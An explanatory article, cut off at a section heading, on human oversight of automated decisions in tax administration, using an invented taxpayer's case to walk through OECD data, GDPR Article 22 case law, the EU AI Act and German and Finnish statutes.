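# Human oversight of automated decisions in tax administration, and why taxpayers want a person involved

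## How tax authorities automate decisions and where people take part

Automated decision-making in tax administration is the use of software to check returns, calculate tax, choose whom to audit, impose penalties and collect debts, all of which tax officials once did by hand. Human oversight means that people supervise this software and can change its results. An official may have to approve each decision, may watch the system as a whole, or may see a case only after the taxpayer complains. Countries differ in how much human oversight they use, and taxpayers disagree about how much there should be. Many want a person involved, while some expect software to be less biased than an auditor.

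The OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026) recounts how Blaise Pascal designed his mechanical calculator in the 1640s to spare his father, a tax commissioner in Normandy, long nights of arithmetic. The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries that publishes much of the comparative data on tax authorities. Today's tax software falls into two broad kinds. Rule-based systems apply rules that people wrote in advance, such as "if the employer reports a higher salary than the employee does, use the employer's figure". Machine learning systems derive their own prediction rules from past cases, such as thousands of old audits and their results. The University of Antwerp, which keeps a public repository of such tools, dates tax authorities' growing use of machine learning to 2004.

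### One return through five steps

Karin Holt, an invented taxpayer in an invented country, is a physiotherapist. She earns a salary from a clinic and also treats private patients, who pay through a booking website. Last year the website collected €11,000 for her. She refunded €2,000 to patients who cancelled, so she correctly reported €9,000. However, the website sends the tax authority only the gross figure of €11,000.

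Holt's return first goes through data matching and assessment. Software compares her figures with those from her employer, her bank and the website, and finds a gap of €2,000. It can then send her a query, pass the return to an official, or bill her using the higher figure. The bill would be an automated assessment, a calculation of tax due that software makes and issues without an official deciding the individual case. At a tax rate of 30%, it would charge Holt €600 that she does not owe. An official who took up the return could ask the website for its refund records and correct the figure. If no official does, Holt has to notice the error herself and dispute it before the deadline.

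Automation is ordinary practice in tax administration. Around 80% of the 54 members of the OECD's Forum on Tax Administration, a body of national tax authorities, receive data directly from taxpayers' business systems, according to the OECD's *Tax Administration Digitalisation and Digital Transformation Initiatives*. About 60% can fill in the whole return for many income taxpayers, according to the OECD's *Welcome to the tech-enabled tax administration of the future* (2025). If a return meets preset criteria, 76.9% of authorities process it and send out the assessment without human intervention for personal income tax, 64.8% for corporate income tax and 74.0% for value added tax (VAT), according to the OECD's *Services* (2025).

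Matching of this sort is usually rule-based, which makes it fairly easy to oversee. An official or a lawyer can read the rule, compare it with the statute, and see how €11,000 led to a bill for €600. However, every practitioner who uses the same website and gives refunds will receive the same wrong bill. Somebody has to correct the rule or the data it uses, because correcting Holt's return alone leaves the other bills unchanged.

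Tax authorities next select cases for audit. They use a risk filter, which is a set of rules or a statistical model that picks out returns or people for checking. The OECD's *Compliance management* (2025) describes Chile's filter for mining groups, which is close to the rule-based kind. It sorts the groups into low, medium and high risk on four set measures, including the effective business tax rate and the tax burden over three years. A machine-learning filter might instead give Holt a score of 0.83 because people with mixed income, high car expenses and a mismatch in their data often owed more tax in past audits. Nobody wrote a rule that such people are suspicious, and the score is a prediction about her, so an official cannot compare it with the statute. Officials can check how often high scores turn out to be right, whether they fall more heavily on some groups, and whether anything is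 wrong with the return in front of them. The past audits also need scrutiny, because a model that learns from them will repeat any habits the auditors had in choosing cases.

An official can drop the case, limit it to one question or open a full audit. If the filter selected Holt wrongly, she loses time and may have to pay an accountant, even if the audit clears her. According to the OECD, an average of 59.8% of audits across 40 jurisdictions led to an adjustment in 2023, so about four in ten did not. The average includes audits selected by any method, so it does not measure the software's error rate, but it gives an idea of how many people go through an audit that finds nothing to correct.

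The difference between calculation and discretion begins to matter with the penalty. Suppose the law in Holt's country sets a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax for carelessness and allows an official to waive it in deserving cases. Software can reliably calculate that 20% of €600 is €120. Deciding whether Holt was careless requires a judgement about facts, some of which are not on the return, such as what she knew, what she read on the website and whether she was ill. Deciding whether to waive the penalty involves discretion, which is the legal power to choose between outcomes after weighing the circumstances. Someone reviewing a calculation can only correct it, but an official with discretion can reach a different result even when the figures are correct. Legislatures can remove this discretion by making the penalty follow automatically from the gap in the data. Software can then apply the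 law correctly, but no official has the power to act on Holt's explanation. A mistake would leave her with a €120 penalty and a record of carelessness, which may raise her risk score next year.

A dispute in Australia shows how easily people confuse different kinds of software in public debate. Santhebennur (2026), in *ATO denies using AI for taxpayer obligations*, reported that the Australian Taxation Office denied using AI to make compliance decisions or to determine what a taxpayer owes. A tax specialist had questioned how the office could issue more than 84,000 director penalty notices, which can make company directors personally liable for their company's unpaid tax, in one financial year. That is over 330 for every working day. The notices could still have been automated, since rule-based software can produce letters in any number without AI. The denial is also consistent with the OECD's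 description of machine-learning models that the office uses to identify potential non-compliance, because a model can flag a taxpayer and leave the decision to a person.

Holt has overlooked the letter in her online tax mailbox, and €720 is overdue. In collection, software can send reminders, rank debts, withhold a later refund, or order a bank or employer to pay the authority directly. It can also decide requests to pay in instalments. The OECD found that 48.1% of administrations automatically approve or refuse these requests for personal income tax. Japan's tax agency uses one model to predict whether a phone call, a visit or a letter will work best with a given debtor, and another to predict when the person will answer the phone. The response rate rose by 8.6 percentage points in the year to June 2024, compared with calls made without AI. An error in predicting when someone will answer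 leads only to a badly timed call, but if software wrongly empties Holt's bank account, she may miss her rent, and a refund three months later will not undo that. An official could prevent this by pausing collection, agreeing to instalments or taking hardship into account, but only before the money is taken.

The last step is the objection, a taxpayer's formal request that the authority reconsider a decision. Taxpayers can file one online in 88.5% of administrations for personal income tax. In Brazil, software groups similar appeals and suggests text to the officers who handle them, according to the OECD's *AI in Government*. Such grouping would help Holt if the software put her case with other disputes about refunds, but it could hurt her if it put her case with those of people who had hidden income and suggested text for a refusal. The officer can cancel both the assessment and the penalty.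 But if the officer only compares the assessment with the website's report, the two will match, because the assessment was based on that report. After this step, Holt would usually have to go to a tribunal or court, where a dispute over €720 can cost more than it is worth.

### Forms of human involvement

Three arrangements are common in tax systems. With a human in the loop, a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect, so an official signs off Holt's penalty before the letter goes out. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system and can step in, but does not approve each decision. They might notice that bills to physiotherapists had tripled in a week and stop the run without looking at Holt's case. Under review by exception, software decides ordinary cases and sends unusual ones to an official. Which cases the official sees depends on what counts as unusual.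 If the threshold for a mismatch is €5,000, the software treats Holt's return as ordinary and no official sees it.

People can also intervene before a system handles any returns. The OECD reports that the technical, business, security and legal departments of Spain's tax agency examine each AI project, and all of them must approve it before it can go ahead. Such checks can catch a bad data source early, but they happen too soon to take anyone's particular circumstances into account. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, reported that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has hundreds of uses for AI and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

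A decision about a person is solely automated if no human has a real influence on the outcome. This may be true even when an official's name is on the decision, for example if a clerk approves every item on a list. Meaningful human intervention is review by someone with the authority, information and time to change the result. This distinction has important legal consequences in Europe, where Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions but leaves room for exceptions in tax law.

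Holt's reviewer needs authority, information and time. Authority includes both the legal power to cancel the €600 and a workplace where officials can overrule the software without having to justify themselves each time. The reviewer also needs to see where the €11,000 came from and be able to get the refund records, because a screen that shows only "income understated by €2,000" gives no basis for disagreeing. An official with 60 flagged returns to review in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, and a call to the website may take longer. This pressure has been growing. The OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025) reports that the number of inhabitants per full-time tax employee rose by about 15% on average between 2014 and 2023, and that 60% of administrations reported shrinking staff.

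Even a well-equipped reviewer may accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency called automation bias. Researchers have tested tax officials for it. An overworked official may know that a check is missing, but one affected by automation bias sees no need for the check because the figure on the screen already looks like an answer.

Machine-learning models at the IRS already flag unusual returns, and a further stage compares them with other data for signs of fraud or identity theft. The agency is now piloting an AI agent, software that carries out a series of steps by itself, to "build a case" from what remains, and a person then decides. *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026), a research note from Contestability, relays this account from the news site FedScoop. If the agent leaves out a document that favours the taxpayer, the person who decides may never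 learn that it exists.

### How many tax authorities use AI, and for what

Among the tax administrations in the OECD's survey, 9% used AI in 2016 and 29.8% in 2018. By 2023, 69.0% of 58 administrations used it and another 24.1% were introducing it. In April 2026, the OECD said that over 90% of forum members had AI or were introducing it, but that figure also refers to 2023. The administrations report these figures themselves, and the OECD does not validate them.

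The best source for individual tasks is a separate inventory from 2024. The OECD gives the shares for fraud detection and risk assessment, and *The Use of AI in Tax Administrations* (Stenbøg, 2026), a set of OECD slides, adds three more tasks. The percentages are probably shares of the administrations that use AI, rather than of all administrations. All five correspond to whole numbers out of 39, and 39 of the forum's 54 members would be 72%, which fits the OECD's figure of "more than 70%" for AI users in the same inventory. The right-hand column converts the percentages on that assumption.

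| Task for which administrations use AI, 2024 | Published share | Probable share of all 54 forum members |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting tax evasion and fraud | 74.4% | 54% |
| Assessing risk | 64.1% | 46% |
| Virtual assistants for taxpayers | 59.0% | 43% |
| Helping officials make administrative decisions | 43.6% | 31% |
| Recommending actions | 41.0% | 30% |

Tax authorities use AI most often for detection and risk assessment, where it helps choose whom to examine. They use it less often to help with the decisions themselves, and the figures do not measure how often officials depart from the software's suggestions. The term "AI" is also used loosely. The OECD includes "classic rules-based approaches", and the International Growth Centre's *Harnessing AI and data for tax administration* (2026) uses the term to cover machine learning, big data tools and wider data analysis. Automation does not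 depend on AI, since the share of forum members that send out income tax assessments without human intervention is slightly higher than the share that use AI at all.

Counting the tax authorities that use AI therefore reveals little about oversight. To compare national systems, one has to know what the software decides in each, who can change the decision, when they can change it, and what information they have. In Holt's case, software decided that her private income was €11,000. An official could change that figure once she objected, which was after the bill, the penalty and the demand for payment, and the official's file contained only the gross figure.

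## GDPR Article 22 and its exception for tax law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, and it has bound tax authorities as well as companies since May 2018. Article 22 generally prohibits software from making important decisions about people without human involvement. EU countries can pass laws that allow such decisions with suitable safeguards, and their tax authorities rely on this exception when they issue assessments automatically. If Karin Holt, the invented physiotherapist, lived in an EU country, the tax authority would need such a law to bill her €600 without involving an official.

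### What Article 22 prohibits

Article 22(1) gives people a right not to face a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU treated the article as a prohibition in principle rather than a right that people have to claim. An authority can therefore break it even if no taxpayer complains.

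The prohibition applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has serious enough effects. The Court reads "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation as well as a formal ruling. Holt's assessment is plainly a decision, but a reminder that her return is due next week probably isn't, because it doesn't determine anything about her.

Automated processing does not have to involve AI. Guidelines from the European data protection authorities give the example of speeding fines based purely on camera evidence, and a tax bill that software produces by subtracting one figure from another is similar. Some legal commentators disagree, because recital 71 describes the decisions in question as "evaluating personal aspects" of someone, and they argue that applying a tax rate to a figure evaluates nothing personal. (Recitals are numbered explanations at the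 start of an EU law that help courts interpret it but create no duties of their own.) The text of Article 22 favours the broader reading, since it treats profiling, the use of data to evaluate or predict something about a person, as only one form of automated processing. The Court's two leading rulings on the article concerned credit scores, so they do not settle the point for simple arithmetic.

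A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or duties, as a tax bill does. Under the guidelines, the criteria for "similarly significant" effects are whether a decision could seriously alter a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its impact lasts, and whether it could lead to exclusion or discrimination. If software chose a bad time to phone a debtor, the effect would be far too minor to qualify.

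Article 22 protects only people, because the GDPR covers data about "natural persons" and not data about companies as such. It therefore does not apply to the corporate income tax assessments that many authorities send out without human intervention. Holt is protected because she runs her practice in her own name. If she moved the practice into a limited company, an automated corporate tax bill on the same €2,000 would fall outside the article, even though she alone would bear the loss. A later decision to make her personally liable for the company's tax would bring her back under Article 22.

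### How a national law can permit automated tax decisions

Article 22(2) exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A tax bill is not a contract, and people can rarely give free consent to an authority that has power over them. Tax authorities therefore use the exception for authorisation by law, in Article 22(2)(b). That law must apply to the authority and must itself lay down suitable measures to safeguard the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. Germany and Finland have passed tax statutes of this kind.

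It is unclear how explicitly the law must authorise automated decisions. Almost every tax code gives the authority a power to assess tax, and a government could argue that this covers assessment by software. But Recital 71 refers to decisions "expressly" authorised by law. An old power to assess tax is also unlikely to include safeguards against software errors, so it would probably not meet the exception's other requirement.

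The same recital gives the example of a law that allows automated decisions for "fraud and tax-evasion monitoring and prevention purposes". That describes a risk filter better than routine assessment, and Holt, who reported her income correctly, has not evaded tax. But the recital introduces the example with "including", so legislatures can authorise other kinds of tax decision too.

Article 22(3) guarantees at least the right to human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision, but only if the decision rests on a contract or on consent. If a law authorises the decision, Article 22 leaves the choice of safeguards to the legislature. Read alone, the article would let a country offer taxpayers an appeal to a court and regular checks of the software, but no official who could reconsider their case.

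Recital 71 supports the opposite reading, because its list of safeguards includes human intervention and applies "in any case". In SCHUFA, the Court relied on this recital when it said that a national law under Article 22(2)(b) must require sound statistical methods, measures to reduce and correct errors, and protection against discrimination, and must give people at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and challenge the decision. A government could reply that the case was about credit scoring and that its outcome depended on a different question. Even so, a tax statute that gives people no access to an official is now hard to defend. An ordinary objection procedure may be enough if an official decides the objection and can change the result.

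Article 22(4) also prohibits basing these decisions on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, unless the person explicitly consents or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both exceptions require suitable safeguards. Tax returns often contain such data. A deduction for medical costs can reveal an illness, and a church tax reveals a religion. If Holt explained that she made a mistake because she was ill, her explanation would be health data as well.

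Article 23 separately allows legislatures to restrict many GDPR rights, including those in Article 22 and the right to see one's own data, to protect important public interests such as taxation. Any restriction must be necessary and proportionate and respect the essence of fundamental rights. The law must also specify, where relevant, the purpose, the data, the extent of the restriction and the safeguards against abuse. A legislature could use this power to let the authority hide a risk score from Holt while it prepares an audit, but permanently hiding all scores from all taxpayers would be much harder to justify.

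In a 2022 case (C-175/20), the Court held that a tax authority cannot depart from the basic principles of data protection unless legislation under Article 23 allows it to. The Latvian tax authority had asked an online advertising site for data from car advertisements, including the sellers' telephone numbers, and the Court held that the GDPR applied to the request.

Criminal tax investigations come under another EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive. Its Article 11 also prohibits solely automated decisions with adverse legal effects or other significant effects unless a law authorises them, but it explicitly requires that law to provide at least a right to human intervention. A taxpayer under criminal investigation therefore has a clearer right to human intervention than one who disputes an ordinary tax bill.

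### When human involvement is meaningful

A tax authority can also stay outside Article 22 by having an official take part in the decision. The EU's data protection authorities explained what this requires in guidelines finished in February 2018, which their joint body, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed that May. The official must have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider all the relevant data, and have a real influence on the outcome. If officials routinely apply the software's output, the decision is still solely automated, even if one of them signs it. The tax authority should also record in its assessment of the system's risks how far people are involved and at what stage.

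A hurried official who sees only "income understated by €2,000" would struggle to meet this test, even with full legal power to cancel Holt's bill, because the relevant data include the refund records, which nobody has looked at.

The guidelines are not binding on courts, but judges have asked similar questions. In 2023, the Court of Appeal in Amsterdam considered a case in which Uber, the ride-hailing company, had blocked the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had. A tax authority that says an official checks every case should likewise expect to have to prove it.

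The legal role of human intervention depends on when it happens. If an official makes a real judgement before the bill goes out, the bill is not a solely automated decision and the authority needs no exception. If the official reviews the case only after Holt objects, the bill was solely automated when it reached her, and the later review is one of the safeguards that make it lawful. The GDPR does not require the review to come before the decision takes effect, which matters most when the decision is to take money.

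Many tax decisions are hard to classify as either solely automated or human. Software may select the return, work out the adjustment and draft the letter, while officials make small choices in between. Article 22 applies only to solely automated decisions, so a court first has to work out which of these steps was the decision.

### SCHUFA and tax risk scores

The SCHUFA case (C-634/21) began when a lender refused a loan to a person the Court called OQ. SCHUFA had sent the lender a score, a statistical prediction of how likely OQ was to repay. When OQ asked how the agency had calculated the score, SCHUFA disclosed it and outlined its method in general terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that it had made no decision, because it only supplied information and the lender decided.

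The Court disagreed and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

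The ruling suggests that a tax risk score could be a decision even if an official formally opens the audit. Suppose a filter gives Holt a score of 0.83, and officials audit 980 of every 1,000 people with scores above 0.80. The score then practically determines who gets audited. If officials audit only 400 of the 1,000 after reading the files, their own judgement matters. The Court did not set a percentage, and the rate alone would not settle the question, because officials may follow the score nearly every time after checking the files and finding that it was right.

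SCHUFA may not carry over so easily. In that case, one company produced the score and another used it, whereas a tax authority usually does both. Holt can ask that authority for an explanation, so the gap in protection that worried the Court is smaller. The ruling also concerned contracts, and a loan refusal has a more obvious effect than the start of an audit. But the Court's concern that the rule could be evaded also applies within a single organisation. If an authority could escape Article 22 by placing an official between the score and the audit letter, it would have little reason to give that official time to think.

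The gap could reappear if another body supplies the score. *Error 404* (Hadwick, 2023) mentions Transaction Network Analysis, a data-matching model that the EU's network of anti-fraud officials uses to find a type of value added tax fraud. A national official who receives a warning from a shared system like this may be no better able to explain it than OQ's lender was. But in many such cases the trader is a company, which has no rights under Article 22.

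### What explanation the authority owes

In February 2025, the Court ruled on explanations of automated decisions in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The customer and the agency disagreed about how much information this required.

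The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would meet this standard, because most people could not understand them. The Court suggested that the agency could meet it by telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

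This would be easy to provide for Holt's assessment. The authority could tell her that it used the website's figure of €11,000 instead of her €9,000, and that it would not have sent the bill if it had used hers. She would see at once that the website's figure left out her refunds. The authority might also tell her that the mismatch between the figures accounted for much of her risk score of 0.83, and that she would have scored 0.45 without it. She would then know which document to send without seeing the statistical model.

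Tax authorities worry that people who know how a filter works will learn to avoid it. Dun & Bradstreet raised a similar objection based on trade secrets, and the Court ruled that a data protection authority or a court must see the disputed information and weigh the interests in the particular case. National law cannot exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. Tax authorities can also rely on Article 23, so they may be able to withhold more than a credit agency can. But explaining one result reveals much less than disclosing the full list of factors and weights, which weakens the case for refusing any explanation.

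The GDPR guarantees this information "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22. If choosing a taxpayer for an audit is not such a decision, she may have no right to learn why the software chose her.

### The eKasa ruling in Slovakia

National constitutions can require more than the GDPR does. Slovakia's eKasa system of online cash registers sends each receipt's details to the tax authority at the time of sale. A group of members of parliament challenged the law behind it, and the Slovak Constitutional Court ruled in 2021 (PL. ÚS 25/2019). The court objected to the collection of identifiers that could link purchases to individual buyers, and also considered how the authority could use software to analyse the data on businesses. According to Hadwick, the court found that machine learning had increased the state's surveillance power so much that the law needed a specific framework, with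 safeguards designed for the risks of abuse.

The court required three kinds of safeguard. People must be able to know that the automated assessment exists, how far it reaches and how it affects them. They must have effective individual protection against its errors, so that somebody remains responsible for a decision and can explain it. Collective supervision of the whole system, before and during its use, must also check the quality of its data and models and the mistakes it makes.

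Article 22 applies to individual cases, which leaves a gap that collective supervision fills. A review of Holt's bill does not change the other bills based on the website's figures, but a supervisor who sees that such bills keep being overturned when taxpayers object can stop them all. Supervision also covers risk filters, whether or not a score counts as a decision. The ruling binds only Slovakia, and practice elsewhere may be very different. In 2023, Hadwick wrote that most tax administrations in the EU used AI for enforcement without a specific legal basis.

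### Four tax decisions under Article 22

On the broader reading of Article 22, Holt's automated assessment meets every condition for the prohibition. It is a decision, no official took part, and it creates a debt of €600. The authority therefore needs a statute with safeguards. Review by exception does not change this for her, because officials who study unusual returns have no influence on the ordinary ones. It remains open whether Article 22 covers simple arithmetic at all, and whether an objection that Holt has to file herself before a deadline is a sufficient safeguard. The deadline weakens that safeguard if the bill does not show that the €11,000 came from the website.

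The answer is most uncertain for audit selection. An audit can oblige Holt to produce records and answer questions, and in many countries the order that opens it is a formal legal act. This supports the view that selection has legal effects. But selection alone does not change what she owes, and a court could regard it as a preparatory step. Random audits make the question harder, because software that draws names by lot also decides who must go through an audit, yet few lawyers would associate Article 22 with a lottery. Risk filters raise concern because they evaluate people and can repeatedly pick out the same kind of person. If an official really examines the file before opening the audit, the problem largely disappears.

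A penalty of €120 has a clear legal effect, so software can impose it without human involvement only if a statute allows it. If the penalty follows automatically from the gap in the data, the statute can be fairly simple. If it depends on carelessness, which software cannot judge from the return alone, an automated decision may be unlawful under national tax law even if it complies with the GDPR.

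Human rights law adds a further protection. The European Court of Human Rights can treat a tax penalty as criminal, whatever national law calls it, and in Jussila v. Finland (2006) it did so for a surcharge of only about €300. Holt's penalty could also qualify, which would give her the right to a fair hearing before an independent court. That right would not require a human official to impose the penalty in the first place.

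Taking €720 from Holt's bank account plainly affects her enough to meet Article 22's threshold. A tax authority has only a weak argument that the seizure carries out the earlier assessment, and is not a new decision, if someone has to consider anything new, such as whether she has already objected, whether the account is shared or whether she can still pay her rent. A new decision needs its own authorisation, and a statute on automated assessments may not cover collection. Even with a suitable statute, an official who steps in only after the seizure can satisfy the guidelines' test and still be too late to help her.

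### Tax authorities under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to their risk. It covers machine-learning risk filters but not software that only carries out rules written by people, such as the matching program that produced Holt's bill. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, which include recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and law enforcement, but not taxation.

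Under Recital 59 of the EU AI Act, AI systems "specifically intended to be used for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities" should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems, even though tax officials look for people who break the law. A filter that picks ordinary returns for audit would therefore usually not be subject to the high-risk duties, but one that helps criminal investigators profile suspects could be high-risk.

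A taxpayer picked out by a filter that is not classified as high-risk misses two protections in the Act. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role that a high-risk system listed in Annex III played in a decision that seriously affects them. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it would help someone whose case was decided by an official who relied heavily on a score.

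Hadwick criticised this treatment in 2023, when the Act was still a draft and the passage on tax authorities was in recital 38. At the time, public sources showed at least 70 AI systems at tax administrations in 18 member states. Hadwick objects to light rules for what the article calls coercive systems, which gather data on people, score them and select them for audit, but accepts such rules for chatbots and similar services, which carry little risk for taxpayers.

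In most cases, a tax offence is criminal rather than administrative only because the person acted intentionally. Risk filters compare what people declare with what seems statistically likely, which does not detect intention. The same filter examines careless people, fraudsters and those who have done nothing wrong. Duties such as testing and documentation only make sense before a filter is used, but investigators learn whether an offence was criminal only afterwards. Countries also define tax crimes differently, so identical filters could fall into different legal classes.

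The final Act kept the distinction, so the criticism still applies. One partial answer is that the Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which its maker has to state in advance. That solves the problem of timing, but a tax authority that builds its own filter can then influence which duties it has by how it describes the purpose.

Hadwick's main example, the Dutch childcare allowance scandal, fits the argument less well because it involved a benefit that the tax authority happened to administer. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, so a similar model could be high-risk today even though a filter for tax returns would not be. This distinction looks rather arbitrary, because the same officials could use the same technique on the same family and have different duties in each case. Hadwick proposes a separate law for tax enforcement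 or a separate entry for it in Annex III.

Even for high-risk systems, the duties do not start until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Representatives of the member states confirmed a deal to delay the duties on 13 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026). The Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments vote on laws, adopted the change on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026), and it took effect in July.

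### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The article currently begins with a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The proposed version would instead state that such decisions are allowed if one of the existing grounds applies. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised this as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

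The immediate effect on tax authorities would be small. Authorisation by law would remain one of the grounds for automated decisions, with the same requirement for safeguards, so tax authorities would still need a statute. The new structure could matter more in disputed cases such as audit selection, because courts tend to interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly and might read the conditions of a permission more generously.

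In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, asked for clarifications to the Commission's wording to make the change "meaningful and legally sound", according to the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*. They wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, as the Court of Justice had explained it, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

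The member states moved in the same direction. An early Council draft appeared to drop the new structure for Article 22, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. In its May 2026 draft, the Council of the EU (2026) kept the right not to be subject to automated decisions and the exception for national law. The draft still guaranteed human intervention only for decisions based on contract or consent, not for those authorised by national law.

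The remaining part of the Commission's idea mainly concerned contracts. In a further draft from June, the Council of the EU (2026) explained that a company may use a solely automated decision for a contract even if a human could have made it. If several automated methods work equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive. This would help banks and insurers, but it makes little difference to a tax authority that acts under a statute.

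The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can start only when the European Parliament also has a position, which Rudl expected in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Any line of the text could change before the institutions reach a deal (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The original Article 22 still applies in the EU, but the United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, has already replaced its version.

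## Germany and Finland: automatic tax assessments with staff handling the exceptions

Germany and Finland let software issue income tax assessments without an official, and both have the kind of statute that Article 22 of the GDPR requires for this. The main difference for taxpayers is when they can reach a person. A German taxpayer can write in a field on the tax form to have her return sent to an official before the assessment. Finnish law guarantees access to a person after the assessment for anyone who objects to it.

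### The German Fiscal Code

Germany's rules are in the Fiscal Code (Abgabenordnung), the federal statute on tax procedure. The legislature rewrote the relevant parts in 2016, and the changes took effect in 2017. The 16 states run the tax offices that assess income tax, but they all follow this code and develop much of their software together. The government's main argument for the reform was that the offices were overloaded. In its draft law, *Entwurf Modernisierung Besteuerungsverfahren* (2015), it warned that without new rules the tax administration might, in the medium term, be unable to work as the constitution requires.

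Section 155(4) allows tax offices to issue, correct and cancel assessments entirely by software, using what the taxpayer declared and information the office already has. They may do this only if nothing gives an official a reason to handle the case personally.

Section 88(5) allows tax offices to use a risk filter to look for such reasons, and sets minimum requirements for it. *Artificial Intelligence, the Rule of Law and Public Administration* (Daly, 2024) lists these requirements in English. Officials must fully check the returns that the filter picks out and a sufficient number of returns drawn at random. They must also be able to choose other returns for a full check. The authorities must regularly review whether the filter works as intended.

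A filter finds only the errors its rules cover, so random checks are the best way to discover errors that nobody anticipated. Officials who select returns themselves can use local knowledge. An official who has just dealt with a builder's false invoices may want to see the returns of the builder's business partners, even if their figures look ordinary. The regular review should then turn these discoveries into better rules. Daly sees such explicit and narrow provisions as typical of countries that expect the law to limit official power as well as authorise it. But the code doesn't define a "sufficient" number of random checks or how thorough they should be, and auditors later found serious problems with both the checks and the reviews that rely on them.

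If a return could lead to a fully automated assessment, section 150(7) requires the form to have a free-text field where taxpayers can enter anything they think an official should deal with. Under section 155(4), an entry in this field counts as a reason for an official to handle the case. In review by exception, the authority normally decides which cases are exceptions, but here taxpayers can make their own case an exception without proving that it is unusual.

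The same subsection covers figures that employers, health insurers and other bodies must report to the tax office. These count as the taxpayer's own statements unless she enters different ones. If she leaves her salary line empty, she adopts her employer's figure, including any mistake in it. Section 175b reduces this risk by requiring the office to correct an assessment if the reported data were wrong to her disadvantage, generally even after the deadline for objections.

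### Four returns and one filter

The real thresholds are secret, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose the filter stops any return with work expenses that are above €3,000 or have risen by more than half since the previous year, and each euro of deductions saves 30 cents in tax.

Weber, a warehouse worker, claims €2,400 in work expenses, up from €2,300 last year, and his salary matches his employer's report. The filter finds nothing to check, so the software issues the assessment without an official reading the return. According to the *BdSt-Bearbeitungs-Check* (2025), an annual survey by the German taxpayers' association Bund der Steuerzahler, people in his position hear back within 10 to 14 days. State averages for all income tax returns ranged from 39 to 54 days.

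Yilmaz, an engineer, has rented a second flat near her new job and claims €6,200, up from €2,500 last year. The filter stops her return and flags the flat for an official to check. The official asks for the lease and receipts, accepts €5,200 and refuses €1,000, which costs her €300 in tax. She has also entered a €400 insurance premium twice by mistake, but the official will probably not notice. Officials are generally supposed to work through only the points that the filter raises, according to *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, the audit office of the state of Rhineland-Palatinate.

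Brandt, a nurse, claims €2,640 for commuting 40 kilometres on 220 days, at 30 cents a kilometre. The filter would let her return through, but the software selects it at random, as it does with 2% of returns. An official has to check the whole return, and a route planner gives the distance as 30 kilometres. The deduction falls to €1,980 and Brandt pays €198 more in tax. The authority also learns that its filter can miss overstated distances.

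Karin Holt, the physiotherapist, reports €9,000 from private patients. She uses the free-text field to explain that the booking website's figure of €11,000 does not subtract €2,000 in refunds. An official therefore has to handle her return, and can ask for the refund records and accept her figure. Holt avoids the €600 bill and the penalty and debt collection that would have followed.

But to do this, she had to know before filing that the website would report the gross figure. If she found out only from the assessment, she would have one month to object. Objecting is free, and an official reconsiders the whole case. This can raise her bill, but the official must warn her first, and she can then withdraw the objection. The free-text field works best for people who already know what is unusual about their case, and it helps little with an error that first appears in the assessment. Using the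 field may also mean a longer wait.

### The share of returns that no official sees

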